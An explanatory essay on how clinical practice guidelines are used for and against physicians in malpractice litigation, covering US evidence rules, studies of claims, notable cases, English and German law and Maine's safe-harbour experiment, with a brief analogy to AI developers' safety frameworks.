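# Clinical practice guidelines in malpractice litigation and what they show about standards an industry sets for itself

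## What is a clinical practice guideline, and how does it reach a malpractice trial?

A clinical practice guideline is a systematically developed statement meant to help practitioners and patients decide on care for a particular condition or situation. One guideline covers how often to repeat a colonoscopy in a patient who has had polyps, and another lists the treadmill-test results that point to serious heart disease. Doctors write most of the respected guidelines for other doctors. When a patient sues, lawyers on either side may show the jury a guideline as evidence of what the defendant should have done, though its authors mostly did not intend that use.

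Guidelines are an old and well-documented example of a self-set standard, a written rule in which a profession, hospital or company describes how its own people should behave. Companies that build advanced AI now publish such standards too, called safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. These frameworks are starting to appear in lawsuits, and courts have little experience with them but decades of experience with medical guidelines.

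### Who writes guidelines, and why

The standard definition of a guideline comes from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. *Of Swords and Shields* (Mello, 2001) traces the rapid growth in guidelines to research in the 1970s and 1980s, which found that doctors in different parts of the United States practised very differently. By 1994 one review had counted more than 1,600 guidelines.

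Specialty societies, such as the associations of cardiologists and obstetricians, produce the guidelines that carry the most authority. They want to reduce avoidable injuries and unnecessary treatment. According to Mello, they also had a defensive motive, because insurers were writing stricter guidelines and doctors wanted something to counter them with. Society guidelines tend to be loose. The American Medical Association calls its own "parameters" to suggest a minimum and a maximum with room for judgement in between.

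Governments became involved later. In 1989 Congress created a federal agency, now the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, whose work included guidelines, and several states started their own guideline projects, partly to reduce malpractice costs. Hospitals write protocols to train staff and keep care uniform from one shift to the next.

Health insurers pay for treatment, so they use guidelines to decide what to pay for and to spot doctors who cost too much. Liability insurers pay when a doctor loses a suit, so they use guidelines to prevent claims. One in Utah and one in Colorado required doctors to follow obstetric guidelines as a condition of cover. Courts have been wary of insurers' standards. In *Wickline v. California* (1986), a California court warned that a doctor who gives way to a payer's limits against his own medical judgement cannot blame the payer afterwards. A Colorado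 appeal court refused to treat a liability insurer's guidelines as relevant evidence. *Clinical Practice Guidelines as Learned Treatises* (Recupero, 2008) reports the judges' reasoning that the guidelines belonged to an insurance contract and did not reflect a standard the profession generally recognised.

Guidelines also differ in how specific they are. Anaesthetists can handle most patients in much the same way, so their guidelines can be exact, while guidelines on depression leave a great deal to the psychiatrist's judgment. In court, a lawyer can hold a doctor to a precise instruction far more easily than to a suggestion.

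### Negligence and the weight of custom

A patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the patient suffered actual harm. Guidelines bear almost entirely on breach. To decide whether a doctor breached the duty, a court compares the doctor's conduct with the standard of care, which is the conduct the law requires of a defendant. In medicine, that is roughly what competent practitioners in the same field regard as acceptable.

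In most of negligence law, custom (what members of a trade usually do) is only evidence of reasonable care. The classic authority is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau had broadcast a worsening forecast the evening before, and one of the masters testified that he would have sought shelter had he received it. But the only radios on board were the masters' own, and they did not work. Only one tug line supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand did not accept that as an excuse. He wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". Later courts quote this rule, although the case did not require one so strong, since Hand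 also found that tug owners had no settled custom about radios either way.

Courts have taken the opposite approach to medicine. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, describes the conventional view that only professionals may set their own legal standard, which physicians do through their customary practices. A doctor who departs from custom faces a serious risk of liability, and one who follows it faces almost none. The usual justification is that jurors can judge for themselves whether a tug ought to carry a radio, but not whether a surgeon picked the right technique. Hall (2025), in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, treats this deference to custom as the governing principle of professional liability. He quotes the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law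 called Restatements, for the rule that a jury may not second-guess professionals where they agree on how to do something.

The best-known exception is the Washington Supreme Court's decision in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling first saw her ophthalmologists for nearsightedness in 1959, and from 1963 she returned repeatedly with problems they attributed to her contact lenses. They first measured her eye pressure in October 1968, when she was 32. She had glaucoma, and her remaining vision was a central patch about five degrees high and ten wide. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease.

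Under the normal rule, that would have ended the case. Instead, the court quoted Hand and observed that the test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap. It held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, leaving only the damages for a new trial. The majority did not work out what it would cost to test some 25,000 younger patients for each case found. Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought it "illogical" to call the doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession commonly prescribed. He thought the court was really moving towards strict liability, or liability without fault.

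*Helling* did not spread to other states. In Washington, medical societies and insurers lobbied the legislature to pass a statute undoing it, and it did. The state's courts interpreted the statute in a way that left the ruling standing, but Mello still described Washington as atypical a quarter-century later.

The general rule has since shifted a little. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved a Restatement of malpractice law that defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent, and treats custom as evidence of it. Nikolic (2026), in *Regarded as Competent*, describes this as a move from professional behaviour to professional judgement. Restatements do not bind courts, and many states still instruct juries in terms of custom. The new Restatement also does not revive *Helling*. It includes an example on similar facts in which the patient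 loses, having no expert and relying on a common-sense comparison of costs and benefits. Still, the change ought to suit guidelines, because they record what experts think doctors should do, and Mello concluded that in most instances they do not match what doctors actually do.

### One guideline goes to court

The Tennessee Court of Appeals' decision in *Frakes v. Cardiology Consultants, P.C.* (1997) illustrates the steps clearly. In August 1993, Gary Frakes, aged 44, saw a cardiologist named Harry Page about chest pain. A technician stopped his treadmill test early because of severe pain. Page read the traces, decided that they did not justify admitting Frakes to hospital, and sent him home, telling him to return the next day for another test. About three hours after he got home, Frakes's heart stopped. His widow sued. Page conceded that Frakes would probably have lived through the night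 in hospital, so the dispute was almost entirely about breach.

Page's lawyer had a table from a brochure by the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association. It listed the treadmill results associated with a poor prognosis or more severe heart disease. Before a jury can hear about a document like this, the lawyer has to show that it is relevant, which for a guideline means that it reflects accepted care and covers the patient's condition. Relevance was easy to show here because the suit depended on how a doctor had read a treadmill test.

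Hearsay is a bigger obstacle. It is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that the statement is true, and courts normally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the author. Nearly every guideline is open to this objection because the committee that wrote it hardly ever testifies. Lawyers usually get around the objection with the learned-treatise exception. Rule 803(18) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have copied in some form, lets a lawyer use a passage from a treatise, periodical or pamphlet if two conditions are met. First, an expert witness, or occasionally the judge by taking notice of the work's standing, must establish it as a reliable authority. Second, an expert must rely on the passage or be questioned about it in cross-examination. The jury hears the passage read aloud but does not receive the document. Recupero explains that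 this restriction is meant to stop jurors from overvaluing the text or hunting through the rest of it.

Before the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, lawyers could usually use a treatise only to discredit the other side's expert, and they coached their own experts never to admit that any text was authoritative. Tennessee's rule still lets lawyers use a treatise only to discredit a witness, not as proof.

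Page's lawyer at first stayed within that limit. The widow's expert, Virginia cardiologist Richard Crampton, had testified that the standard of care required immediate admission. On cross-examination, the lawyer took him through an enlarged copy of the table, item by item. Crampton acknowledged that the table represented a consensus and that nothing on Frakes's traces was abnormal by its figures, but he insisted that the test had stopped too soon for the abnormality to reach a diagnostic level. Page and another cardiologist then each testified that the table was the accepted standard, and the trial judge let the jury take it into the jury room over the widow's objection that it was hearsay. The jury found for Page.

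The Tennessee Court of Appeals was uneasy with the idea that hearsay stops being hearsay once a witness adopts it. It upheld the verdict anyway because an expert could have written the same list on the board. Judge William Koch, concurring, wanted to go further and admit properly authenticated guidelines as proof in their own right. He added that following a guideline should not necessarily establish due care, and that departing from one should not establish negligence.

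In most states, a guideline is some evidence of the standard of care, but jurors may prefer the testimony of an expert witness who disagrees with it. Mello also reports that when the patient offers the guideline, many courts have presumed that it sets the standard and required the doctor to show why it did not apply.

It is harder to see how jurors use a guideline, but the New York Appellate Division's *Halls v Kiyici* (2013) gives some indication. A gastroenterologist had recommended that a woman at high risk of a second cancer wait three years before her next colonoscopy, and she developed a second cancer within two. He defended the interval with his association's guideline. The jurors asked for the guideline twice during deliberations, and soon after getting it the second time they found for him by five votes to one. The appeal court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told them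 plainly that guidelines are recommendations and that following them is not, in itself, good practice. The outcome was different in an earlier New York case, *Hinlicky v Dreyfuss*, where the state's highest court allowed a published flow chart as an illustration of how an anaesthetist had reached his decision.

### The same guideline on both sides

*The Role of Practice Guidelines in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Mackey and Liang, 2011) uses lawyers' terms for the two ways a guideline can enter a case. Its use is inculpatory when the plaintiff cites it to show that the defendant's care was inadequate, and exculpatory when the defendant cites it to show that the care was adequate.

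Both sides in a trial can accurately quote the same guideline, as an invented case shows. A man of 58 falls off a ladder, hits his head and vomits once. An emergency doctor examines him and sends him home without a scan, and overnight he suffers a bleed that leaves him disabled. The emergency physicians' society recommends a scan for patients who are over 65 or have vomited more than once. It also recommends that nobody go home after a head injury without another adult to watch them for 24 hours. The doctor's lawyer cites the first recommendation, because the patient met neither condition for a scan. The patient's lawyer cites the second, because the man lives alone and the doctor never asked. The patient must still prove causation, which here means showing that a companion would have noticed something in time. The American Law Institute would also let the doctor's argument stand without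 an expert's opinion more readily than the patient's.

### Guidelines, hospital protocols and company rules

The defendant's peers write a profession's guideline, and it carries weight in court because it is presented as the view of the field. The defendant may never have read it, and can argue that other respectable doctors practice differently.

When a hospital is the defendant, its own protocol is easier to get into evidence, because hearsay rules generally do not exclude a party's own statements when the other side offers them. In *Price v. Cleveland Clinic Foundation*, a dispute over paternity blood tests, the court held that papers an employer had used to train staff were not hearsay when offered against the employer. On Recupero's reading, a guideline that a hospital uses for training could therefore reach the jury as a physical document, without the learned-treatise exception. The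 plaintiff can still lose after the protocol is admitted. In a Mississippi case, a burn patient relied on his hospital's own standards, and on national guidelines, for turning patients every two hours to prevent bed sores. The hospital won after two experts testified that these were suggestions and that his condition justified leaving him on his back, because turning him had blocked his airway.

A company's managers or engineers write its internal rules for that firm alone, without the backing of a profession. Such a rule is evidence of what the firm thought prudent, which may be more or less than its competitors do. Companies outside the recognised professions also lack the doctors' privilege, so *The T.J. Hooper* applies to them in full. A court could find a rule too lax even if every firm in the industry had adopted it. An AI developer's safety framework most closely resembles this kind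 of rule, although developers publish their frameworks, while many company rules stay internal until a plaintiff's lawyer asks for them.

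## Have guidelines been used more to accuse physicians or to defend them?

In the malpractice claims researchers have counted, patients' lawyers used guidelines against doctors about three times as often as doctors' lawyers used them in defence. This ratio is based on 16 insurance files from the early 1990s. It leaves out the cases, possibly many, that lawyers turned down because the doctor had followed a guideline.

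### A count of insurance files

Almost everyone who writes on this question starts from *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (1995), in which Hyams and colleagues reviewed 259 malpractice claims opened between 1990 and 1992, from the files of two American liability insurers. They took every obstetric and anaesthetic claim and a random sample of the others. They used insurers' files instead of law reports because, as Mello notes, published court opinions represent less than one per cent of the suits patients bring.

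Guidelines played a part in only 17 of the 259 claims, or 6.6%. They were used against the physician in 12 of those and in the physician's defense in four, and the researchers could not classify the last one. Of the doctor and patient characteristics they checked, only a longer relationship between the two made a guideline more likely to come up, and with so few cases that may be due to chance.

Obstetrics and anaesthesia are over-represented in this sample. Anaesthetists had unusually precise guidelines, and some insurers had made obstetric guidelines a condition of cover, so the 6.6% figure may well be too high for malpractice claims in general.

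The widely cited three-to-one ratio is uncertain because it comes from only 16 files. If guidelines were used equally often to accuse and to defend physicians, a sample of that size would still split 12 to 4, or more unevenly, in either direction about one time in 13. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true proportions reasonably compatible with the count, runs from about 48% inculpatory to about 93%. An even split falls just inside that range, and so does a ratio of twelve to one. If two of the 12 inculpatory files had gone the other way, the split would have been 10 to 6, and few people would have based an argument on it. The interval also assumes that the files are a random sample of American claims, but they are not, because they came from two insurers.

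### What the lawyers reported

The researchers also mailed a questionnaire to 960 randomly selected malpractice lawyers, and 578 replied. According to these lawyers, once a suit is under way, the use of guidelines counts against the physician in 54% of cases and in the physician's favor in 22.7%. This ratio of about 2.4 to one is close to the ratio in the files.

Later accounts have muddled these percentages. *Clinical pathways get mixed results in court* (1997), a news article, gives them as shares of lawyers, with 54% having used national guidelines against defendants and 23% on a defendant's behalf. That would be a much weaker finding, since a lawyer who had used guidelines once in twenty years would count as much as one who used them every month. The original paper's abstract is the better source, and it gives the percentages as shares of cases.

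Mello reports more of the survey's results:

| What the lawyers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one case a year in which a guideline played a role | 48% |
| At least one case a year in which a guideline played an "important" role | 36% |
| A guideline influenced a decision to settle | 27% |
| A guideline influenced a judge or jury in the past year | 22% |
| A guideline influenced a decision to bring a case | 31% |
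| A guideline influenced a decision not to take a case (patients' lawyers only) | 26% |

Lawyers who spent more than half their time on malpractice encountered guidelines more often than other lawyers. The most common source was the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (28.4%), followed by hospitals' own procedures and protocols (22.7%). A hospital protocol is often more binding on staff than a society's guideline, and a patient's lawyer can usually get it into evidence more easily. Some of the guidelines used against physicians in the survey may therefore have been rules that a hospital wrote for itself rather than the profession's guidelines.

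Once a suit was under way, lawyers used guidelines much more often to accuse physicians than to defend them. But when lawyers were deciding whether to sue, guidelines encouraged suits only slightly more often than they discouraged them, as the last two rows of the table show: 31% had brought a case partly because of a guideline, and 26% had declined one. Hyams and his colleagues therefore reported that a guideline that seems to clear the doctor leads lawyers not to sue.

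### The cases that leave no file

American patients' lawyers usually work for a share of the award and pay for expert witnesses up front, so they have good reason to refuse a case they expect to lose. When a lawyer turns a patient away because the doctor followed the guideline, the guideline has protected the doctor completely. But no insurer opens a file, so researchers who count files miss these cases.

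To see how much this can matter, suppose 1,000 patients suffer injuries of a kind that a new guideline covers. The doctor's care matched the guideline in 600 cases and did not in the other 400. Before the guideline came out, lawyers had no quick way to tell these cases apart and took on 10% of each group, so they brought 60 suits against doctors whose care matched it and 40 against doctors whose care did not.

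Once lawyers can read the guideline, they take 5% of the cases in which the doctor complied with it and 20% of those in which the doctor departed from it. Suits against compliant doctors fall from 60 to 30, while suits against the others rise from 40 to 80.

A researcher then reads the 110 files and finds that the guideline helps the patient in 80 of them, or 73%, which is almost exactly the proportion in the real files. She might conclude that the guideline has been bad for doctors, even though 600 of the 1,000 are now half as likely to be sued. The guideline has mainly moved the risk from these doctors, who complied with it, to the 400 who did not and are now twice as likely to be sued. It has not helped the profession as a whole, because the total number of suits has risen by ten.

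The 73% figure could also arise if the guideline protected nobody. Lawyers might have kept taking 10% of the patients whose doctors complied, but become much more willing to take the rest, accepting 40% of them.

| Lawyers' response to the guideline | Suits where the doctor complied (600 injuries) | Suits where the doctor departed (400 injuries) | Share of suits that look inculpatory |
|---|---|---|---|
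| They ignore it | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| They decline more compliant cases and take more of the others | 30 | 80 | 73% |
| They decline no extra cases and take many more of the others | 60 | 160 | 73% |

The files look the same in the last two rows, even though following guidelines halves a doctor's risk in one and doesn't change it in the other. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know how many injured patients never sued and what care they received.

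The ratio also depends on how often doctors follow guidelines. If only 400 of the 1,000 doctors had complied, 60% of the suits would appear inculpatory even if lawyers never looked at the guideline. Mello concluded that most guidelines do not match what doctors do, so part of the three-to-one ratio may well reflect how often doctors departed from guidelines in 1990.

The rates in the example are far higher than real ones, though the percentages in the last column would be the same if every rate were a tenth as large. Mello cites a Harvard study of New York hospitals in 1984 that found one malpractice claim for every seven negligent injuries. That ratio overstates how often negligently injured patients sue, because about 85% of the claims came from people who had not suffered a negligent injury. When the researchers matched claims to medical records, they found that only 1% to 2% of patients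 injured by negligence had filed a claim. Because so few injuries lead to a suit, a small change in which cases lawyers prefer could greatly change the mix of cases in insurers' files.

Lawyers do seem to filter cases in this way. Gregory Moore, a doctor and lawyer, comments on this in *Beware of Reversal of an Anticoagulated Patient with Factor IX*, an emergency department case report. He writes that patients' lawyers feel very confident when a doctor has broken a hospital's guidelines, and admit that negligence is very hard to prove when the doctor has followed them. This is one practitioner's impression, but it fits the survey.

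The strength of this filter is unknown. The survey's 26% is the share of lawyers who declined at least one case in a year partly because of a guideline. A lawyer who turned away one patient counts the same as one who turned away thirty, and another firm may have taken the patient on. The 5% in the example is a guess, and no published figure exists.

### Deliveries with and without a claim

One way around the problem is to compare patients who sued with patients who did not. Scott Ransom, David Studdert and colleagues did this for childbirth in 2003, with funding from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which reports their results in *Physician compliance with obstetric clinical pathways may protect against malpractice litigation*.

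The researchers identified 290 deliveries at three hospitals that had led to a malpractice claim and 262 that had not. They compared the care with the hospitals' clinical pathways for vaginal and caesarean births, introduced in 1998. A clinical pathway is a step-by-step procedure for handling a particular medical problem, so it leaves less to judgement than most medical society guidelines. A nurse searched the medical records for care during labour that did not follow the pathway.

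Staff had departed from the pathway in 43% of the deliveries with a claim and 12% of those without one. The odds of a claim were nearly six times higher when staff had departed from the pathway. In 79% of the claims that involved a departure, the patient's main allegation was directly about that departure.

Failure to monitor the fetus was the most common departure in both groups, at 31% of departures in the deliveries with claims and 32% in the others. In the deliveries with claims, 9% of departures were incomplete prenatal records, 9% were caesareans that did not follow the pathway, and 9% were failures to diagnose and treat group B streptococcus, a bacterium that can infect the baby during birth.

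Compared with a count of files, this is much better evidence that following a written standard goes with fewer lawsuits, but it is not evidence that the standard itself deterred them. Most of the deliveries without a claim presumably ended well, so the parents had no reason to sue. If following the pathway prevents injuries, the figures would be the same even if no lawyer had ever read it. Difficult labours may also lead to both departures from the pathway and injuries, without either causing the other. AHRQ's summary attributes 36% of all the claims to care that departed from the pathway, which is right only if the departures caused them.

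The comparison also doesn't settle which of the two worlds in the invented example is the real one. In both, a doctor who complies with the pathway is much safer than a colleague who departs from it, and Ransom's figures show that gap clearly. Determining whether the compliant doctor is safer than he would have been without the pathway would take figures from before and after its introduction.

### When the guideline reaches court

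Hyams and colleagues followed up in 1996 by reviewing published court opinions. Mello quotes their conclusion that guidelines had served "as potentially compelling evidence to support either side's case". Court opinions are a worse guide than insurance files to how often each side uses a guideline, because an appeal court writes one only when a dispute over a point of law reaches it. Insurers will often settle when a guideline clearly counts against the doctor, and patients may not sue when it clearly supports him, so the opinions come disproportionately from cases where the guideline doesn't clearly favor either side. They do show how a guideline can affect a case once a judge considers it.

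Physicians who cite guidelines in their defense sometimes win without a trial. In *Moore v. Baker*, a Georgia woman suffered permanent brain damage after surgery to clear a partly blocked artery in her neck. She sued her surgeon for not telling her about chelation therapy, a chemical treatment she regarded as an alternative. The surgeon produced statements showing that five medical bodies, including the American Medical Association and the American Heart Association, did not accept the therapy for that purpose. As Mackey and Liang recount, the judge relied partly on those statements in ruling for him without a trial, and the appeals court agreed.

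*Clinical pathways get mixed results in court* lists other defence successes that Hyams and colleagues had identified. In *Parker v. Southwest Louisiana Hospital Association* (1989), an infant had died suddenly in a hospital nursery. A national guideline recommended continuous observation in line with each nursery's own care plan. The hospital's plan was to check the babies every 10 to 15 minutes, and a defence expert used the guideline to argue that this was acceptable. The expert could argue this because the guideline left the details to the nursery, whereas a guideline that required checks every five minutes would have been evidence against the hospital.

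*Miller v. Rhode Island Hospital* (1993) counts as a defensive use of guidelines only under a generous definition of "use". Staff restrained a severely drunk man who was trying to leave the emergency department, and tested him for internal bleeding without his consent. Rhode Island's highest court found for the hospital. It noted that a defence expert had wanted to testify that the American College of Surgeons' standards oblige doctors to do this test on intoxicated trauma patients, but the expert was not allowed to say so at trial.

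Defendants have also relied on guidelines, but these have not always been enough to protect them. Recupero's *Clinical Practice Guidelines as Learned Treatises* describes a doctor who had followed his professional college's guidelines but could not escape liability on that ground, because the patient's expert testified that the obstetrician had waited too long to perform a caesarean. In *Jewett v. Our Lady of Mercy Hospital*, which Hall discusses, doctors tried to use a guideline to win without a trial, but the court refused because the patient had an expert who disagreed.

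Patients have also succeeded in getting standards admitted as evidence. Recupero describes a case in which Minnesota's highest court admitted a hospital accreditation manual against doctors who said they were not familiar with it. In another case, a doctor had testified before trial that he accepted a set of surgical guidelines as authoritative, and the court left the question of whether he had failed to follow one of their procedures for trial. When a doctor accepts a guideline in this way, the patient's lawyer does not have to prove that it is authoritative.

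Other cases count as both uses because the patient and the doctor each cite a guideline. In a Pennsylvania suit over a missed breast cancer, the patient cited the American Cancer Society, which recommended a mammogram every year from the age of 50, while the doctor cited the obstetricians' college, which recommended only "regular" mammograms and left the interval to the doctor. The court allowed both because enough doctors followed each.

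### A jury that preferred custom to the guideline

A guideline can support a doctor on every point and still not protect him in a lawsuit. In *Winners and Losers*, Daniel Merenstein (2004) describes being sued over a routine physical examination he performed in July 1999, during his third year of training as a family doctor in Virginia. The patient was a well-educated man of 53. Merenstein talked to him about seat belts, diet, sunscreen, colon cancer and whether to have a PSA test, which screens blood for signs of prostate cancer. He noted the conversation in the chart and never saw the man again.

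The next doctor ordered the test without discussing it. The result was very high, and the man turned out to have an aggressive, incurable cancer. He sued Merenstein and the residency programme that had trained Merenstein.

The guidelines strongly supported Merenstein's defence. PSA testing finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, and the treatment can do serious damage. Nearly all the national bodies, including the family physicians' academy, the urologists' association and the American Cancer Society, therefore recommended explaining the risks and benefits and letting the patient choose, as Merenstein had done. National experts testified to this at the trial in June 2003.

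Merenstein had expected the patient to deny that the conversation took place. Instead, the patient's lawyer argued that there should have been no conversation, and that a competent doctor would have just ordered the test. Four doctors testified that they did this with men over 50. In closing, the lawyer attacked evidence-based medicine, which bases treatment on the best available research, as a way of saving money, and urged the jurors to teach residency programmes a lesson. After a seven-day trial, the jury cleared Merenstein and held his residency programme liable for $1 million.

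Merenstein read the verdict as a rejection of national guidelines. Nobody can be sure, because jurors do not give reasons and the account comes from the defendant. But the verdict is less strange than he makes it sound, because the legal standard was what doctors customarily do, and he concedes that more than half of them probably ordered the test without discussion. Where guidelines and custom conflict, a rule based on custom favours the doctors who have not changed their habits. He suggests that one could have called his care better than the standard required, but that argument had no legal precedent.

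The case also shows a weakness in all the counts. Hyams's categories record which side a guideline supported as evidence, but that side can still lose. A reviewer who found Merenstein's file would record an exculpatory use because the defendant relied on the guideline, even though the defence lost a million dollars.

The verdict alarmed other doctors. *How Physicians Approach Prostate Cancer* (2007) describes letters to the journal, sessions at national conferences and legal analyses in other countries. Most of those who commented expected doctors to stop discussing the test and just order it, to be safe. Merenstein admits that he did this himself in the year before the trial. He began to see his patients as possible plaintiffs and also ordered more tests of other kinds.

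### What has changed since the early 1990s

The files that Hyams reviewed are more than thirty years old, from a time when many guidelines were new and a lawyer had to find them in a library. By 2008, according to Recupero, a federal database offered thousands of them online. Even before then, Mello reports, 178 of the 578 surveyed lawyers thought the use of guidelines was increasing, and only seven thought it was decreasing.

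Nobody seems to have repeated the 1995 study's count of insurance files. Mello in 2001, Recupero in 2008 and Mackey and Liang in 2011 all cite that study for the effect of guidelines on litigation. More recent American work also describes both sides using guidelines, but gives no figures. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Medical Malpractice Risk*, San Miguel (2024) tells emergency doctors that both sides now use guidelines as a stand-in for the standard of care. He thinks that following a guideline can protect a doctor, though not completely, and that departing from one raises the risk of a suit, although doctors have successfully defended departures. He advises doctors who depart from a guideline to talk to the patient and write down their reasons.

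There is still little case law on physicians using guidelines in their defense. Hall, who supports giving doctors more credit for compliance, quotes the 2024 Restatement's drafters as basing their rule "more on general principles than on extensive case law". The lack of cases could mean that guidelines rarely help doctors in court, or that they help so effectively that disputes never get there. The published opinions cannot show which explanation is right.

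In cases already in suit, guidelines are probably used more often to accuse physicians than to defend them, as the old ratio indicates. The files and the survey both show this, and lawyers have a reason to prefer cases in which the doctor departed from the guideline. The size of the ratio is much less reliable, because it depends on the number of guidelines, how closely doctors follow them and how lawyers choose clients, all of which could have changed since 1992.

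### England and elsewhere

It is easier to see how English courts weigh guidelines, because a judge decides a medical negligence claim without a jury and has to give reasons. For a long time guidelines carried little weight. Under the rule in *Bolam* (1957), a claim fails if the doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Metcalfe, Pitkeathley and Herring, in *"Advice, not Orders"?*, explain that a doctor could therefore depart from a guideline if he found expert witnesses willing to call the departure acceptable. In *Loveday*, decided in the early 1990s, the judge refused to accept published guidelines as a substitute for experts who had not come to court.

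On its face, the *Bolam* rule makes guidelines more useful to doctors than to patients. A doctor who followed a guideline can present it as proof that a responsible body of opinion supports him, but a patient who cites one has shown only that some responsible doctors would have acted differently, which is not enough to win.

The House of Lords changed the position in *Bolitho* in the 1990s, holding that the court, not the profession, decides whether a practice is reasonable, and that a judge may reject expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis. Guidelines give judges a convenient standard for testing the experts' logic. In *Fotedar* (2005), a case about using a suction device to deliver a baby before the cervix was fully open, the judge gave more weight to guidance from the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists than to the expert witnesses. Metcalfe and colleagues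 report that claimants increasingly argue that departure from a guideline is prima facie evidence of negligence, meaning enough to support a finding unless the doctor rebuts it.

Compliance is not a complete defence in Britain either. In *Montgomery* (2015), a doctor did not warn a small woman with diabetes that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during a vaginal birth. They did, and the child was left with cerebral palsy. The Royal College's written guidance indicated that the woman did not need a caesarean, but the Supreme Court still found for her, because the doctor should have told her about the risk and the alternative. Merenstein, by contrast, had explained the options as the guidelines recommended, and a Virginia jury held his programme liable.

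A 2022 High Court judgment shows that guidelines may settle little even when each side has one. Hailsham Chambers' *Fighting talk*, a note by barristers, describes how Judge Tindal analysed guidelines as "swords" and "shields". The case concerned a patient on dialysis in intensive care who received 400 milligrams of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing. National guidance tied the dose to kidney function, while the unit had its own, poorly worded guideline. Parklane Plowden's *Clinical Guidelines on the Test for Breach of Duty* reports that the court found good and logical reasons for departing from the national guidance in intensive care, and held that relying on a flawed local guideline did not prove the doctor's decision negligent. The doctor won because of his reasons for the decision rather than because he had relied on the local guideline.

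British doctors now have less freedom to treat guidelines as optional. In 2021 their regulator, the General Medical Council, told them they should take account of guidelines from the royal colleges and from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidelines for the health service. A claimant's lawyer can now cite the regulator as well as the guideline.

Figures are as scarce in England as in America. Samanta, Samanta and Beswick (2021), in *Responsible Practice or Restricted Practice?*, gathered data on how lawyers and courts use guidelines, and noted that there was little earlier research. They still regard *Bolam* as the basic test, though they see judges deferring to it less. English solicitors also choose which claims to pursue, so a count of English judgments, like the American files, would miss the claims that lawyers turn down.

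Germany takes a similar position. According to *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines*, departing from a guideline counts as a treatment error there only if the guideline represents the current standard and nothing about the individual case justified the departure. Courts need an expert's report to decide both points, and a guideline cannot replace it. German guidelines are graded by how thoroughly they were developed. An unexplained departure from a higher-graded guideline is riskier, so German doctors, like American ones, are advised to record their reasons at the time.

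*Can Research Articles Published in Medical Journals be Used as Expert Evidence* examined Indian negligence judgments going back to 2004 and found that every type of court able to hold a doctor liable accepted journal articles as expert evidence. It studied research articles rather than guidelines, and reported that only a few studies on guidelines were known anywhere.

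## Should a guideline count for the physician but not against?

In 1990 Maine passed a law that let doctors use certain guidelines in their own defence but stopped patients from using them as evidence against doctors. This was a safe harbour, which protects a defendant who followed a named standard. The law lasted about eight years, and doctors invoked it at most once. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved a much milder rule, which gives a guideline more weight when a doctor has followed it than when he has departed from it. The milder rule is easier to justify, because patients can still present guidelines to a jury, and the difference in weight follows from what patients have to prove.

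### Maine's safe harbour

The project grew out of worries about the cost of health care. GAO's *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, traces it to an informal meeting between the state medical association and the state employees' union. The project's backers believed that doctors were practicing defensive medicine, ordering unnecessary tests to protect themselves against lawsuits, and would not stop without some legal protection.

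Committees made up mostly of doctors chose guidelines in four specialties: anaesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology. Cardiologists could have joined but declined. Most of the guidelines came from national specialty societies. GAO gives the total as 20 but lists only 19, and Smith (2011), in *Maine's Medical Liability Demonstration Project*, also counts 19. Smith was a senior executive of the state medical association and had been closely involved in the project. The state's medical licensing board adopted the guidelines as regulations, and they had the force of law from January 1992.

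A doctor who had joined the project and was then sued could defend himself by showing that he had followed the relevant guideline. This was an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if everything the patient alleges is true. The patient could reply that the guideline did not cover her case or that he had not followed it, but she could not introduce a guideline herself to show that he had broken it. Mello reports that this ban also protected doctors who had not joined. Smith thinks the ban was probably the main reason trial lawyers opposed the bill.

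One of the two emergency guidelines, on neck X-rays, shows what the legislature wanted. Car-crash victims often arrive at hospital strapped to a board, and doctors would X-ray the neck regardless of what their examination found, because they feared being sued. According to Smith, a fracture is extremely unlikely in a conscious patient who has no neck pain and no sign of nerve damage. The guideline told doctors when an X-ray was needed and protected them if they skipped an unnecessary one.

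Guidelines like this can lead doctors to miss injuries, which GAO illustrates with a study of 1,500 skull X-rays. If doctors had X-rayed only the patients with certain symptoms, they would have avoided 435 X-rays and missed one fracture. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has good reason to order all 435. Under a safe harbour he can skip them, but the patient with the missed fracture cannot recover damages from him.

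More than 400 doctors accepted the offer. The project could start in a specialty only after at least half of its doctors had signed up. *Maine shields physicians from malpractice charges*, an early news report, put enrolment at between 90% and just over 97%, depending on the specialty.

### Why hardly anyone used it

Smith says no doctor used the defence in court in eight years. Mello, relying on research published by the end of 1997, reports one case. The legislature extended the project once and then let it expire.

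Evaluators found little effect outside the courtroom either. Mello describes a study of obstetrics that found no significant fall in caesarean sections attributable to the project, and no appreciable improvement in the rates of three complications of pregnancy and labour. Few of the doctors surveyed thought the guidelines had changed their defensive habits or their risk of being sued. The state's Bureau of Insurance concluded that the project had "no measurable effect" on claims, settlement costs or insurance premiums, according to *Clinical Practice Guidelines as Legal Standards*, a fact sheet from the Center for Justice & Democracy, which opposes limits on lawsuits.

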